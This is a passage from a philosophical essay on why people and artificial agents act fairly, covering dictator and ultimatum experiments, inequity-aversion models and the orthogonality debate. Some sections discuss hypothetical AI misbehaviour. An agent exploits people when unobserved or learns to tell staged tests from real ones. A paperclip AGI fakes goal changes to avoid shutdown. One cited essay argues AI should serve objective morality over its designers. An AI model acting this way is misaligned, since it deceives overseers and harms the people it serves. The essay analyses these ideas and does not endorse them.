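In *An Experimental Analysis of Ultimatum Bargaining*, Güth, Schmittberger and Schwarze (1982) paired 42 economics students and gave each pair between 4 and 10 German marks to divide. One student proposed a split. The other could accept it, or refuse and leave both with nothing. Proposers offered 37% on average, and the most common offer was half. When the same students played again a week later, the average fell only to 32%. If both students had cared only about money, the second would have accepted any positive amount and the first would have offered the minimum. In later experiments with this "ultimatum game", people refused offers below 20% about half the time.

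The refusals are better evidence of motive than the offers are. A proposer who offers half may care about fairness or may just fear a refusal. Someone who refuses 2 marks from a stranger gives up money and gets nothing for it later, so she must want something other than money. That might be revenge or self-respect, though, and neither would stop her from taking too much when she divides the money herself.

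The dictator game removes the fear of refusal, because the other person has to take whatever the dictator leaves. In *Fairness and the Assumptions of Economics* (Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler, 1986), students divided $20 with an anonymous classmate in one of two ways: $10 each, or $18 for themselves and $2 for the classmate. About three quarters chose the equal split. But the researchers could see who chose what, and they paid only some of the pairs, which lowered the expected cost of being generous.

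Hoffman, McCabe and colleagues (1994) closed the first of these gaps in *Preferences, Property Rights, and Anonymity in Bargaining Games*. Their dictators privately took money out of envelopes and replaced it with blank slips of paper, so that not even the experimenters could tell who had left what. About two thirds left nothing of the $10, and very few left as much as $4. Most experiments are less strict. Engel (2011) found in *Dictator Games: A Meta Study* that dictators gave away 28% on average across 616 versions of the game, with 36% giving nothing and 17% giving exactly half.

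At the store, A decides whether to take what is already B's, not how much to give her. List (2007) tested this difference in *On the Interpretation of Giving in Dictator Games*. When dictators could only give, about 70% gave something. When they could also take a dollar from the other person, about a third gave something, and when they could take five, about a tenth gave something. This suggests that some ordinary generosity is a way to avoid making the meanest choice available. In another version, both people had earned their money by working, and about two thirds of the dictators neither gave nor took. So people who give little may still leave alone what they think belongs to someone else.

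Nearly all these subjects were students in rich countries. *In Search of Homo Economicus* (Henrich et al., 2001) reports ultimatum games played in 15 small-scale societies of foragers, herders and farmers. Average offers ranged from 26% among the Machiguenga of the Peruvian Amazon to 58% in Lamalera, an Indonesian village whose people hunt whales in large crews. The Machiguenga hardly ever refused a low offer, so proposers risked little by making one. Among the Au and Gnau of Papua New Guinea, some people refused offers of more than half, perhaps because accepting a large gift there creates a debt. Offers were higher in societies where people traded more in markets and depended more on cooperation outside the family for their livelihood.

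Henrich and colleagues published a second round of studies in 2010 that included the dictator game. Average gifts ranged across societies from about a quarter of the money to nearly half. The link between markets and fairness is a correlation, so it doesn't prove that markets make people fair. But the differences between societies are hard to reconcile with the idea that everyone is born with the same attachment to equal shares.

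*Exploiting Moral Wiggle Room* (Dana, Weber and Kuang, 2007) reports the strongest experimental evidence against the flattering view that people act fairly because they value fairness for itself. In the open version, a dictator chose between $6 for herself with $1 for the other person, and $5 each. Of 19 dictators, 74% chose the equal split. In the hidden version, she knew that one option paid her $6 and the other $5, but chance had decided which of them gave the other person $5 and which gave $1. She could find out for free by clicking a button. Of 32 dictators, 44% didn't click. Among those who faced the same payoffs as in the open version, fewer than 40% chose the equal split.

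The samples were small, but the pattern has held up. Vu, Soraperra and colleagues (2023) pooled 22 articles in *Ignorance by Choice* and found that about 40% of people avoid learning how their choices affect others when they can. Many people apparently want to avoid knowingly treating someone unfairly, and the easiest way to do that is not to find out. This motive is different from fear of the other person, and it also falls somewhat short of valuing fairness for itself.

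### A price on inequality

Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed a simple way to write down a concern for equality in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation* (1999). With two people, if person i gets x and person j gets y, then i's utility, the number that measures how good the outcome is by i's own lights, is

U = x − α × max(y − x, 0) − β × max(x − y, 0).

The first penalty applies when i is behind and the second when i is ahead. Fehr and Schmidt assume that people mind being behind at least as much as being ahead (α ≥ β), and that 0 ≤ β < 1. This preference against unequal outcomes, whether one is behind or ahead, is called inequity aversion.

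If A takes 8 and leaves 2, it is 6 units ahead, and its utility is 8 − 6β. The fair split gives it 5, so taking 8 is worse for A when 8 − 6β < 5, or β > 0.5. This condition doesn't include the chance of discovery, so if β is 0.6, A takes 5 even if B can never find out.

A smaller β still matters when there is some risk of discovery. In the calculation of when fairness benefits A, with a discount factor of 0.9, a purely selfish A needed a 17% chance of discovery in each round to prefer fair shares. With β at 0.25, exploiting is worth 6.5 a round to A instead of 8, so a chance of about 8% is enough. People may well be similar, with a weak concern for equality and a modest risk of discovery together keeping them fair when neither would alone. If so, removing either one could have a larger effect than we would expect.

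The α term can make B fight rather than submit. Suppose A is strong enough that a contest gives it 5 and B only 1. If B cares only about units, it submits to exploitation and keeps 2. If B is also averse to inequity, submitting is worth 2 − 6α and fighting is worth 1 − 4α, so B fights when α is above 0.5. This is the same kind of refusal seen in the laboratory, and it protects B as long as A knows that B would fight.

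To fit the experimental results, Fehr and Schmidt suggested that β is 0 for 30% of people, 0.25 for another 30% and 0.6 for the rest. On those figures, 40% of people would take 5 at the unwatched store. The choice between $10 each and a split of $18 and $2 has the same threshold of 0.5, but about 75% of Kahneman's students chose the equal split. When dictators can choose any amount, only 17% give half. β can't be a fixed trait if it varies this much with the setting.

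The hidden version of the Dana experiment is a sharper problem for the formula. Someone who chooses $5 each over $6 and $1 has a β above 0.2. For them, clicking the button is worth 5.5 − 0.5β on average and taking the $6 blind is worth 6 − 3β, so everyone who was fair in the open version should click, but many evidently don't. The formula describes an agent that cares about the final split, while some people seem to care at least as much about how their choice reflects on them.

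### Strength, and the risk of being caught

Hobbes thought that even the weakest person can kill the strongest, by stealth or with friends. People differ in strength, but each has one body that has to sleep, which limits these differences. Software has no similar limit. An artificial agent may start out weaker than the people around it, because they can switch it off or retrain it, but it can run faster on better machines and in thousands of copies. If it became powerful enough, people could end up like the powerless creatures Hume thought justice would not protect.

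An artificial agent may be more or less likely than a person to be found out. People can keep complete records of what it does, which they can't do with a human being, but it may also work faster than anyone can check, or on things that nobody else understands. Designers can also run A through many staged stores that look unwatched but aren't. If A can't tell the staged stores from the real ones, and discovery in a staged store is as bad for it as a contest, then at a discount factor of 0.9 about one store in six has to be staged for this to work. The method stops working as soon as A learns to tell them apart.

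Some researchers have suspected that people behave decently in private because part of the mind still feels watched. Bateson, Nettle and Roberts (2006) hung a picture of eyes above the honesty box in a university coffee room, and people paid nearly three times as much as in weeks with a picture of flowers. But Northover and colleagues (2017) pooled the experiments on whether pictures of eyes make people more generous and found no reliable effect. A lingering feeling of being watched therefore probably doesn't explain much of human fairness, and copying that feeling into an artificial agent might not achieve much.

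### One body and one reputation

A person who cheats a neighbour has to keep the same face and name afterwards, but an artificial agent's owner can rename it or replace it with a slightly altered version. The person it cheated may not know that she is dealing with the same agent.

Copying can also make reputation matter more. Suppose 100 copies of A each manage a store with a different partner, all follow the same policy, and the discovery of one exploiting copy starts a contest at all 100 stores. With a discount factor of 0.9, fair shares are then the better policy if the chance of discovery at each store is at least about 0.18%, instead of 17%. This deters exploitation only if the copies care about their joint takings. The factory controller does, since it wants total output. A copy that cared only about its own takings would be harder to deter, because it might cheat despite the contests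 this could start at the other stores.

Reputation is also fragile, among both people and machines. *Foundations of Cooperative AI* (Conitzer and Oesterheld, 2023) describes an earlier model by Moon and Conitzer in which news of bad behaviour spreads through a social network. As conditions gradually worsened in the model, the group able to sustain cooperation went suddenly from everybody to nobody.

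### Guilt, upbringing and something to lose

Of the things that keep people fair, empathy is the most likely to last when nobody is watching. In *Is Empathic Emotion a Source of Altruistic Motivation?*, Batson and colleagues (1981) had 44 women watch someone called Elaine apparently receive electric shocks, then asked whether they would take her place. Some had to keep watching if they refused, while others could soon leave. To vary empathy, the researchers told some women that Elaine's values and interests were much like their own, and others that hers were very different.

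| Who watched | Helped when leaving was easy | Helped when leaving was hard |
|---|---|---|
| Women who thought Elaine was different | 18% | 64% |
| Women who thought Elaine was similar | 91% | 82% |

The women in the first row seem to have helped mostly to spare themselves an unpleasant sight, since few helped when they could leave. The women in the second row stayed and took the shocks even when they could leave. This is about as good as evidence for an unselfish motive gets, although an egoist can still say they stayed to avoid feeling guilty afterwards, and with 11 women in each cell the exact percentages aren't reliable.

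Railton discusses psychopathy, in which people can be intelligent but feel little guilt or empathy. It's an open question whether any artificial agent has either. Designers can partly substitute for these feelings, for example by adding a penalty for inequality to a system's training reward. But Frank's argument that honest people attract partners depended on feelings that are hard to fake, and a program can easily produce an apology.

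Children also take years to become fair. Fehr, Bernhard and Rockenbach (2008) let Swiss children choose either two sweets for themselves or one for themselves and one for another child. About 9% of those aged 3 and 4 shared with a child from their own playschool or school, compared with 45% of those aged 7 and 8. *The Ontogeny of Fairness in Seven Societies* (Blake, McAuliffe and colleagues, 2015) tested 866 pairs of children aged 4 to 15. In all seven societies, children came to refuse divisions that gave them less than their partner. Older children also refused divisions that gave them more, but only in Canada, Uganda and the United States.

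The second kind of refusal corresponds to β, the term that restrains exploitation, and appears to depend more on how children grow up. An agent that has learned only from its own payoffs has had no such upbringing. A language model learns from an enormous amount of human text, which includes accounts of growing up, but it hasn't spent ten years among playmates who retaliate.

The last thing that keeps people fair is that their own lives can go well or badly, which is why they fear prison and hunger. If an artificial agent's life can't go well or badly, Plato's claim that injustice ruins the unjust person's soul gives it no reason to be fair, and neither does Hume's appeal to peace of mind. Others can still deter such an agent by threatening its goals, as B can by threatening the factory controller's supply of steel, but not by threatening the agent itself.

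### Agents that can read each other's code

Artificial agents have some abilities people lack that should reassure an instrumentalist. For example, programs can sometimes inspect each other before they act, whereas people can only guess at each other's intentions.

Conitzer and Oesterheld give the example of two charitable funds with $10,000 each. Each fund gets 3 units of value from every dollar it spends cleaning up its own town, and 2 units from every dollar that either fund spends on the climate. If both spend everything at home, each gets 30,000 units, and if both give everything to the climate, each gets 40,000. If only one gives to the climate, it gets 20,000 and the other gets 50,000. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so if the funds meet only once, each has reason to spend at home.

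Suppose each fund hands the decision to a program, and each program can read the other's code. A fund can submit a program that cooperates only if the other program is identical. If both funds submit it, they cooperate, and neither gains by switching to another program. This is called a *program equilibrium*, but the programs refuse to cooperate if their code differs by even one character.

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) describes a sturdier version. Its program, FairBot, looks for a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it, and cooperates only if it finds one. Two FairBots cooperate with each other, even though each seems to be waiting for the other. This follows from Löb's theorem, a result in logic which says that if a formal system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true" for some statement P, it can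 prove P.

1. Call the first FairBot's cooperation P and the second's Q.
2. If P is provable, the second FairBot finds the proof and cooperates, so Q is true. In the same way, if Q is provable, P is true.
3. So if "P and Q" is provable, "P and Q" is true, and the system can prove this conditional.
4. By Löb's theorem, the system proves "P and Q", and both cooperate.

The two programs needn't share the same code or even the same programming language. Conitzer and Oesterheld also describe a simpler program by Oesterheld that cooperates outright 1% of the time and otherwise simulates its opponent and copies the result. When two of these programs play each other, each simulates the other simulating it, and so on, until one simulation cooperates outright. The programs copy that result, so both cooperate.

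Gauthier's argument requires people to be translucent, and agents like these are transparent. If B inspects agents first and shares her store only with those she can prove are fair, A has a reason to be fair even though B will never look at the store.

But B has to be able to say no. Barasz and colleagues think FairBot is flawed because it cooperates with a program that cooperates unconditionally, when it could exploit that program without penalty. They therefore designed PrudentBot, which cooperates with FairBot and with itself but exploits unconditional cooperators, so it would exploit a B who would share her store with anyone. Reading another agent's code reveals its hidden intentions but doesn't protect the powerless.

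There is also a practical difficulty, because being able to read the vast number of learned values that produce a neural network's behaviour doesn't make it possible to prove what the network will do. Conitzer and Oesterheld add that program equilibrium leaves the reasoning to whoever submits the programs, and doesn't explain how an agent that learns for itself would come to behave this way.

Artificial agents may also meet copies of themselves. If A and its copy reason identically, A's cooperating is evidence that the copy will too. Under *evidential decision theory*, an agent should choose the act that gives it most reason to expect a good outcome, so A should cooperate. Under *causal decision theory*, only the act's effects count, so A should defect. Whichever theory is right, the argument for cooperating applies only to partners who reason as A does, and a human B probably doesn't.

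### Changing goals to win trust

An artificial agent might also change its goals, not just reveal them. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Strong Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) describes a hypothetical artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with roughly human abilities across the board, whose only goal is to make paperclips. Its programmers are frightened and may turn it off. A promise to respect their wishes won't convince them, since the system would have no reason to keep it once it was out of danger. So it rewrites its goals to give the programmers' wishes the same weight as paperclips, because it can't make any paperclips if it is switched off.

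An agent normally protects its goals, because almost any change to them looks like a loss by its current standards. Miller and colleagues think it will usually change them only if it expects the change to serve its old goals better, it cares how others treat it, and others can see at least part of the change. They reject only a stronger version of Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, that any goal can go with any level of intelligence in every environment. The thesis still holds as a claim about which minds are possible.

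An agent that made itself fair in this way would be carrying out literally Hume's advice about choosing one's own dispositions.

But an agent changes its goals to improve its bargaining position, and the goals that do this needn't be fair. Miller and colleagues describe two agents who get $100 if they can agree how to split it. If one visibly can't stand to get less than $80, the other will probably settle for $20. At the store, B would get 3 from a contest, so if A had visibly made itself unable to accept less than 6.9, it could expect B to accept 3.1.

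The ability to change goals also weakens reputation as a reason to be fair. An agent has less to lose by breaking its word if it can regain trust by rewriting itself afterward. It would gain even more by faking the change. Miller and colleagues consider an agent that hides a program to restore its old goals later. Other agents will look for such tricks and demand evidence that is hard to fake. They may also treat any agent that could make itself honest but hasn't as dishonest.

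None of this helps anyone the agent doesn't need to impress. Miller and colleagues say that an AGI that quickly became the most powerful being around would probably not change its goals.

### A predator that leaves something behind

Thompson (2025), in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, thinks self-interest could often protect people even from an agent like that. He considers an artificial superintelligence, far more capable than any human, that gives human welfare no weight. It needs zinc to make paperclips, and people own the zinc. He then removes people's defences one by one.

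At first, governments can punish theft, but they will do so only if the theft would harm them more than punishing it would. The superintelligence therefore trades when the theft would be large but can steal small amounts unpunished. Later, the superintelligence is too strong to punish, but people can move to the territory of a rival that takes less, so it has a reason not to drive them away. Finally, people can neither punish it nor leave, and their only protection is that they will produce less if it takes everything.

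Thompson writes S for what it gets by taking everything once, s for what it gets in each later round from people who have given up producing much, and T for a steady "tax" that leaves them just enough to keep working. It prefers the tax when

d × (S − s) ≥ S − T,

where d is its discount factor. Suppose that B works the store and produces 10 units a round as long as she keeps 2, and that if A ever takes all 10, it gets only 4 in each round after that. Then S is 10, T is 8 and s is 4, and A prefers the tax whenever d is at least one third. Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient, since it has no natural lifespan, so he expects it to meet conditions like this one easily.

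A gets 8 and B gets 2, as in a round of exploitation. A exploits B at a rate she can survive and never keeps to the fair share, so this restraint isn't even instrumental fairness. B's welfare doesn't appear in Thompson's condition, which gets easier to meet as the tax rises. If B would go on producing with only half a unit left, A would need a discount factor of just 0.08. Thompson says the same logic covers a superintelligence that enslaves people. It would feed and educate them if that raised their output.

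Even this limited protection assumes that T is larger than s, meaning that A gets more from a working B than from a ruined one. Thompson defends this assumption on the grounds of comparative advantage. A has better things to do than dig zinc, so it benefits from leaving the digging to people. But that doesn't guarantee that keeping people costs less than replacing them. Suppose A can install machines that also produce 10 units a round and need no share of the output. It then gains 2 units a round by getting rid of B. At a discount factor of 0.9, this is worth doing if the machines cost less than 20 units, and at 0.99 if they cost less than 200. Greater patience therefore gives A more reason to replace B, though in Thompson's model it protects her.

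His last case is a superintelligence that gets only one chance to take anything. People can respond by producing only what they need to live on, so that there is nothing worth stealing. A moderately patient superintelligence will then pay them in advance to produce more. This is the most attractive outcome for people since the first case, because they get a market price for their goods. It requires that people can refuse to work, because a superintelligence that can force them to work has no need to pay.

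Thompson concludes that the worst outcome requires three failures at once: people can't punish the superintelligence, they can't leave, and it is short-sighted. This is a useful warning against assuming that power and indifference lead straight to extermination. But he counts several outcomes as avoiding catastrophe that many people would call catastrophic.

### Working out what people would agree to

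Thompson's superintelligence works out how much people will put up with, but an agent could instead work out what they would agree to. According to *resource-rational contractualism*, a theory by the cognitive scientist Sydney Levine and several colleagues, people do roughly this when they make moral judgments. Ideally, everyone affected by a choice would negotiate and reach terms that benefit them all. That is usually impossible or far too slow, so people use shortcuts. They imagine how the negotiation would go, ask what would happen if everybody did the same thing, or follow a rule that has worked before. They put in more effort when the case is unusual or the stakes are high.

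One of these shortcuts has good experimental support. In *The Logic of Universalization Guides Moral Judgment*, Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2020) asked people about a fisherman who starts using a more powerful hook. One such hook does no harm, but the fish would die out if many people used them. People judged the fisherman more harshly when many others also wanted the hook, even though he would be the only one to use it.

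*Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (Levine, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) proposes building AI systems that use similar shortcuts to approximate what the people affected would agree to. At the store, A could follow the rule of equal shares instead of negotiating with B every round, and think harder only when something changed, such as B falling ill and needing 7.

Whether this produces fair shares depends on what kind of agreement the system imagines. Rompikuntla and Shivnekar, in *The missing moral content in contractarian models*, object that the theory mixes two traditions, one about what self-interested people would settle for and another about what people can justify to each other. They argue that when one side is much stronger, we can't explain people's moral judgements without standards of fairness beyond strategic self-interest. At the store, imagined bargaining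 of Gauthier's kind would give a stronger A more than half, while Scanlon's test may still favour 5 each. Lloyd, in *Animals, future generations, and resource-rational contractualism*, adds that the theory has trouble explaining people's moral judgements about animals and future generations, who can't bargain. Levine, Chater and colleagues accept in their reply, *Agreements and disagreements with resource-rational contractualism*, that such criticisms have helped to clarify the theory's limits, and they revise it in response.

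Gabriel and Franklin, in *Fair contracts for artificial intelligence?*, are guarded about extending the theory to AI, although both also signed the 2025 proposal. They favour a modified version centred on impartial deliberation, which they think could identify principles for AI systems and help those systems reason efficiently. An impartial A could reason from something like Rawls's original position, where its strength in a contest would no longer earn it a larger share.

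This is a better target for designers than imagined bargaining, but it still only lets A identify the fair division. The factory controller could use the same shortcuts to predict which divisions B would object to, and then take 8 whenever B couldn't find out.

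## Whether a better reasoner would be fairer

If Parfit and Scanlon are right, an agent A that knows what would be fair and exploits B anyway is overlooking a reason not to. We might hope, then, that artificial agents will become fairer as they become better at reasoning. This hope depends on what A has reason to do and whether recognizing a reason would change what A does.

### Five versions of the store

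The table below compares four views of the store. The egoist measures A's good by how many units A takes, as Thrasymachus would. The bargain theorist follows Hobbes or Gauthier and thinks A has reason to be fair only to the extent that fairness serves ends A already has. B is a person who lives off the store, and in the last two versions she can't find out what A takes.

| Version of the case | Egoist | Bargain theorist | Parfit | Scanlon |
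|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B are equally strong and have a long future together | take 5 | take 5 | take 5 | take 5 |
| B can never find out | take 8 | take 8, unless A has come to value fair shares | take 5 if B's need is clearly greater, otherwise perhaps either | take 5 |
| B finds out but can't retaliate | take 8 or more | take 8 or more, unless A has come to value fair shares | take 5 if B's need is clearly greater, otherwise perhaps either | take 5 |
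| A's only goal is factory output | whatever is good for A, if anything is | take 8 | take 5 | take 5 |
| A learns why its designers trained it to be fair | take 8 | take 5 if A still wants equal shares | same as before A learned this | take 5 |

All four agree about the first version, as long as B is likely enough to notice exploitation. They agree because being fair doesn't leave A worse off in the long run.

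If the factory controller's existence can't go well or badly for it, egoism gives it no reason to take either 5 or 8. So an egoist can't defend what the controller does with B's steel, even though people often treat egoism as the main rival to fairness. Plato would disagree with most of the egoist's column. He thought fairness was always best for the fair person, so for a human A he would write "take 5" in every row.

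Parfit's view gives a stronger case against the controller than against a hungry exploiter. If A and B both need the units badly, A's need might give it sufficient reason to take 8. The controller has no such need, so it has no reason to take the steel unless the factory's goods benefit someone. Scanlon's test gives a similar result, because the controller has no life that equal shares could make worse, and so apparently no complaint against them. But if the factory makes medicine, patients who need it may have a complaint, and the fair division might change.

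Parfit and Scanlon think B's claim isn't weakened if she can't retaliate. It may well be stronger, since weak people are often poor too. Scanlon has more trouble with a B who can't understand or make objections, such as a horse. One option he considers is to let a trustee object on the animal's behalf.

The egoist and the bargain theorist disagree about what A should do once it learns why it was trained. The egoist thinks A should stop giving away 3 units a round, because it has discovered that it was doing so for its designers' benefit. The bargain theorist thinks taking 5 still serves A's wish for equal shares, if A keeps that wish after learning where it came from. For Parfit and Scanlon, A's reason is that B would otherwise go hungry, which is true however A was trained. The discovery might still make A less sure of its moral beliefs.

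### From having a reason to acting on it

The table shows what A has reason to do, and someone who accepts Parfit's or Scanlon's column can't yet predict what A will do. To predict that a good reasoner would be fair, they need something like this argument:

1. A has decisive reason to take 5.
2. A good enough reasoner would recognize this.
3. An agent that recognizes a decisive reason will act on it.
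4. So a good enough reasoner would take 5.

Step 2 assumes that careful thinkers can discover moral truths and that more intelligence helps. In *Dialogue*, a conversation from January 2026 about whether there is a natural concept of goodness for intelligent systems to find, one participant argues that neither humans nor language models have found one yet. On this view, people reason fairly well about situations close to ordinary experience and badly about everything else. One test of whether they have found it is whether they know what an entity with power over everyone else should do. The version of the store in which B can't retaliate comes closest to that situation, so if the participant is right, A might reason very well and still be unsure what it owes her.

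Step 3 links reasons to motivation. It is related to moral internalism, which in a strong form says that anyone who sincerely judges that she morally ought to do something is necessarily motivated to do it. Externalists think someone could make that judgement without being motivated at all. Dung, in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* (2024), discusses an argument by the mathematician Olle Häggström that combines internalism with the claim that there are objective, knowable moral truths. On this argument, a superintelligence would know these truths and be motivated to act on them.

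Each premise is reasonably popular on its own. Dung cites a 2020 survey in which about 65% of specialists in the foundations of ethics accepted or leaned towards objective moral truths, while 41% accepted or leaned towards internalism and 45% towards externalism. If belief in objective moral truths were independent of internalism, about 27% of these specialists would hold both views. Dung thinks that believing in objective moral truths makes someone more likely to be an externalist, so the true figure is probably lower.

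Many internalists also claim only that moral judgements motivate people who meet some condition, such as being psychologically normal or practically rational. Parfit's view is similar, since he thinks fully rational agents respond to the reasons they believe they have. But a very intelligent artificial agent might not meet the condition. Even strong internalism implies only that a moral judgement provides some motivation, whereas step 3 requires enough for the agent to act on the judgement. If A's judgement that it ought to take 5 motivates it only as much as 1 extra unit would, A will still take 8 to gain the extra 3.

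The standard objection to internalism is the amoralist, who can write excellent papers on ethics and give good moral advice but has no inclination to follow it. Psychopaths may be real examples. Strong internalists usually accept that such people could exist but deny that they make genuine judgments about what they ought to do. On one account, an amoralist who says "I ought to" only means that other people would call the act obligatory.

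Dung uses this reply to show that internalism can't do what Häggström wants. Suppose A writes a flawless essay on why exploiting B is wrong, then takes 8. A strong internalist says that A hasn't made a sincere moral judgement, but B still goes hungry. If recognizing a reason includes being moved by it, step 3 is safe but step 2 is doubtful, since A might understand every argument without being moved. If recognizing a reason means only understanding the arguments, step 2 is more plausible but step 3 is doubtful. Either way, greater intelligence doesn't guarantee that A will take 5.

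A modest version of step 3 still has some support. People do sometimes change how they live after hearing an argument, and artificial agents might too. The essay *a conflict between ai alignment and philosophical competence* assumes AI designs in which philosophical beliefs can influence motives and behaviour, and suggests that this is true of AI now and for the foreseeable future. It concludes that if there is an objective morality, such a system should probably serve it instead of its human designers. Designers who count on A to discover what is fair therefore have to accept that A might reach a conclusion they dislike, for instance that their own share of the store is too large.

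### Intelligence and final goals

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, is the best-known reason to doubt that better reasoners would be fairer. One natural defence starts from Hume's claim that beliefs never move anyone to act without some desire. If Hume is right, no amount of learning about B's hunger will make A leave B her share unless doing so serves something A already wants.

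Bostrom points out that the thesis could be true even if Hume is wrong. An agent might have moral beliefs that motivate it but also stronger desires that override them, or it might be extremely intelligent without ever forming such beliefs. It might also be built so differently from people that nothing in it clearly corresponds to a belief or a desire. He allows some exceptions, such as an agent that urgently wants to be stupid, which probably wouldn't stay intelligent for long.

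Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean roughly skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to ends. He leaves open whether Parfit's man who ignores pain on future Tuesdays is irrational, because the man could be an excellent planner either way. The thesis is therefore compatible with everything Parfit says about reasons. Bostrom also doesn't claim that designers could easily give an intelligent system any goal they liked.

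Bentham's Bulldog (2023) uses the same example to argue against the thesis in *The Orthogonality Thesis is Not Obviously True*, suggesting that a sufficiently good reasoner wouldn't keep some goals, like indifference to future Tuesdays. The post opens with a remark by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson that anyone who accepts the thesis in practice can't regard education as a means of moral improvement.

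This argument is more convincing for some versions of A than others. The man in Parfit's example already cares about his pain on the other six days, so on reflection he only has to drop an arbitrary exception. If A cared about B's hunger for its own sake, but only while B was watching, A would have a similar exception. Reflection might then lead A to care all the time, or to stop caring altogether, which would be just as consistent. An instrumentally fair A has no arbitrary exception to drop, because being watched affects whether exploiting B serves its goals. The factory controller doesn't care about anyone's hunger on any day, so it has no concern to extend. Education may improve people partly because most of them start with some concern for others.

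In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, Bentham's Bulldog (2026) proposes letting AI systems make most high-stakes decisions, and prefers systems that sometimes change their priorities in response to moral arguments. The subtitle limits this handoff to systems that are already "aligned, coherent, and well-tested". That condition matters because an A that starts with no interest in B's welfare might never change in the right direction.

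### Would a general intelligence question its goals?

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, accept Bostrom's orthogonality thesis under his narrow definition of intelligence but think that people misuse it. The usual argument for fearing AI combines the thesis with a prediction that superintelligent systems would escape human control. Müller and Cannon think this prediction requires general intelligence, the kind people have, but at a higher level. But the thesis is about instrumental intelligence, the ability to find ways to reach a given goal. If "intelligence" has different meanings in the two premises, the conclusion doesn't follow.

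Chess programs play far better than any human but have no information about the world beyond the board, so they don't threaten anyone. An A that could outwit B and all her possible allies, though, would need to understand people, their intentions and the arguments they give each other. Müller and Cannon think such an agent could also ask whether steel output was worth pursuing. They point out that a person raised to value only counting grains of sand could think about that goal and give it up.

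Someone who thinks a general intelligence would keep its goal has to explain how it differs from people. Perhaps it can't reflect on its goals, or it can but never does. It might also reflect without ever changing them, or change them without acting differently. Müller and Cannon reply that humans sometimes do reflect, revise their goals and act on the new ones. This shows that a general intelligence can change its goals, but not that every one would. Nor does it show that changing them would make it fairer, since people have also argued themselves into cruelty.

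Dung answers that Müller and Cannon have shown only that such an agent could revise its goals, not that it would want to. Suppose the controller expects 100 more rounds at the unwatched store. It will get 800 tonnes of steel if it keeps its goal, but only 500 if it comes to value fair shares and acts on them. It judges the change by its current goal, so it sees a loss of 300 tonnes. Better reasoning would help it estimate this loss more accurately but wouldn't give it any reason to accept the loss.

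This tendency to protect one's goals applies whatever those goals are. An A that cares about equal shares has the same kind of reason to avoid becoming an agent that cares only about steel, because that later A would exploit B. So if Dung is right, designers who manage to give A a concern for fairness can expect better reasoning to help protect it. But the tendency has exceptions. Bostrom notes that an agent might delete part of its goals if storing that part uses more resources than it is worth. If A's concern for fairness hardly ever changed what it did, A might drop the concern to save resources, and then exploit B on the rare occasion when the concern would have mattered.

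Dung has to explain why people so often change their goals. He suggests that our truly final goals are biological drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which we don't revise. This isn't very convincing, since people have starved themselves for political causes, and caring about a child doesn't seem to be just a means to staying alive. He also suggests that humans and AI systems may differ, because training might fix an AI system's final goals independently of its reasoning.

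Dung's evidence for this comes from reinforcement learning. Designers can reward a system for almost anything, even something as simple as a video game score, and the system may become very good at getting it. Game-playing systems often find ways to collect points without playing as intended, such as moving in circles indefinitely. They seem to have become skilful without acquiring sensible goals.

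This shows that an agent can be highly skilled at a fairly narrow task even with a silly reward. It is weaker evidence about final goals, because an agent may come to aim at something other than its reward. Dung uses a minimal notion of a goal, in which describing a system's goals means describing patterns in its behaviour. He also leaves open whether many different rewards could produce a system that handles many complex real-world tasks. He says that refuting the orthogonality thesis would require showing that an agent needs certain final goals to have or learn certain abilities.

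### Railton's case for entanglement

Railton's account of human development comes closer to showing this than Dung allows. Railton suggests that responding well to evidence and responding well to ethical considerations may have a common root. If so, designers couldn't remove an intelligent system's sensitivity to harm or unfairness without damaging its ability to solve problems. Railton presents this as a hypothesis and doesn't claim that every possible superintelligence would be moral.

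Railton's argument begins with how infants learn. A baby who refused to rely on her eyes until she had proof that they worked could never get the proof, because she would have to use her eyes to gather it. She has to trust them first and correct her mistakes later. He thinks she has to trust other people first too, because a baby who wouldn't trust anyone without evidence would miss the experiences that could teach her whom to trust. He describes this trust as a cooperative first move, made with no guarantee that anyone will return it.

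Cooperation appears early as well. In their second year, children try to help adults, even strangers, who are failing at a task, without being asked or rewarded. Toddlers who have worked with a partner share what they gain. By three or four, children question an adult's rule if they think it is harmful or unfair. These findings seem to conflict with the behavior of the Swiss children of the same age, who mostly kept the second sweet for themselves, but those children hadn't earned the sweets together. Young children may recognize a fair division of joint earnings some years before they become generous with gifts.

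To learn about other people, children also have to see things from positions other than their own. Railton compares this with foraging animals, which seem to build maps of their surroundings that don't depend on where they are standing. To predict what her brother will do, a child needs to know what he wants, even if she wants something else. Ethical judgement uses the same ability, since it requires estimating how much an act matters to each person it affects.

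Railton finds some evidence for his hypothesis in psychopathy. He cites research finding that psychopaths, despite their popular image as cold and brilliant, have trouble paying attention, controlling impulses and foreseeing bad outcomes, including for themselves. This fits his hypothesis if lacking concern for others tends to go with poor planning. But both problems could come from the same unusual brain development, which software doesn't undergo.

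Railton also mentions "Machiavellian" people, who manipulate others and can do well out of it over the long term. He accepts that they may be quite intelligent by ordinary measures, but answers that exploiting a community is different from building and sustaining one, and that no known human society consists mostly of such people. Self-driving cars, for example, would learn to drive safely much faster if they shared their data than if each kept its own for competitive advantage.

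This is a good argument for building cooperative AI systems, but it has the same gap as Socrates' argument about the gang of thieves. One exploiter among many honest people can learn from them and still exploit them, as Machiavellians do. A is in that position at the store, and so is any artificial agent that learns from a community it doesn't need to sustain.

Dung replies that the ability to reason about morality might well come with intelligence, but the motivation to act morally need not. An excellent model of B's mind would help A understand what hunger means to B, but it would also help the factory controller predict when B will fight. Railton says that an artificial system could model other people's goals and give them weight for their own sake when it chooses what to do. Modeling goals and giving them weight are separate steps, and his evidence about prediction supports only the modeling.

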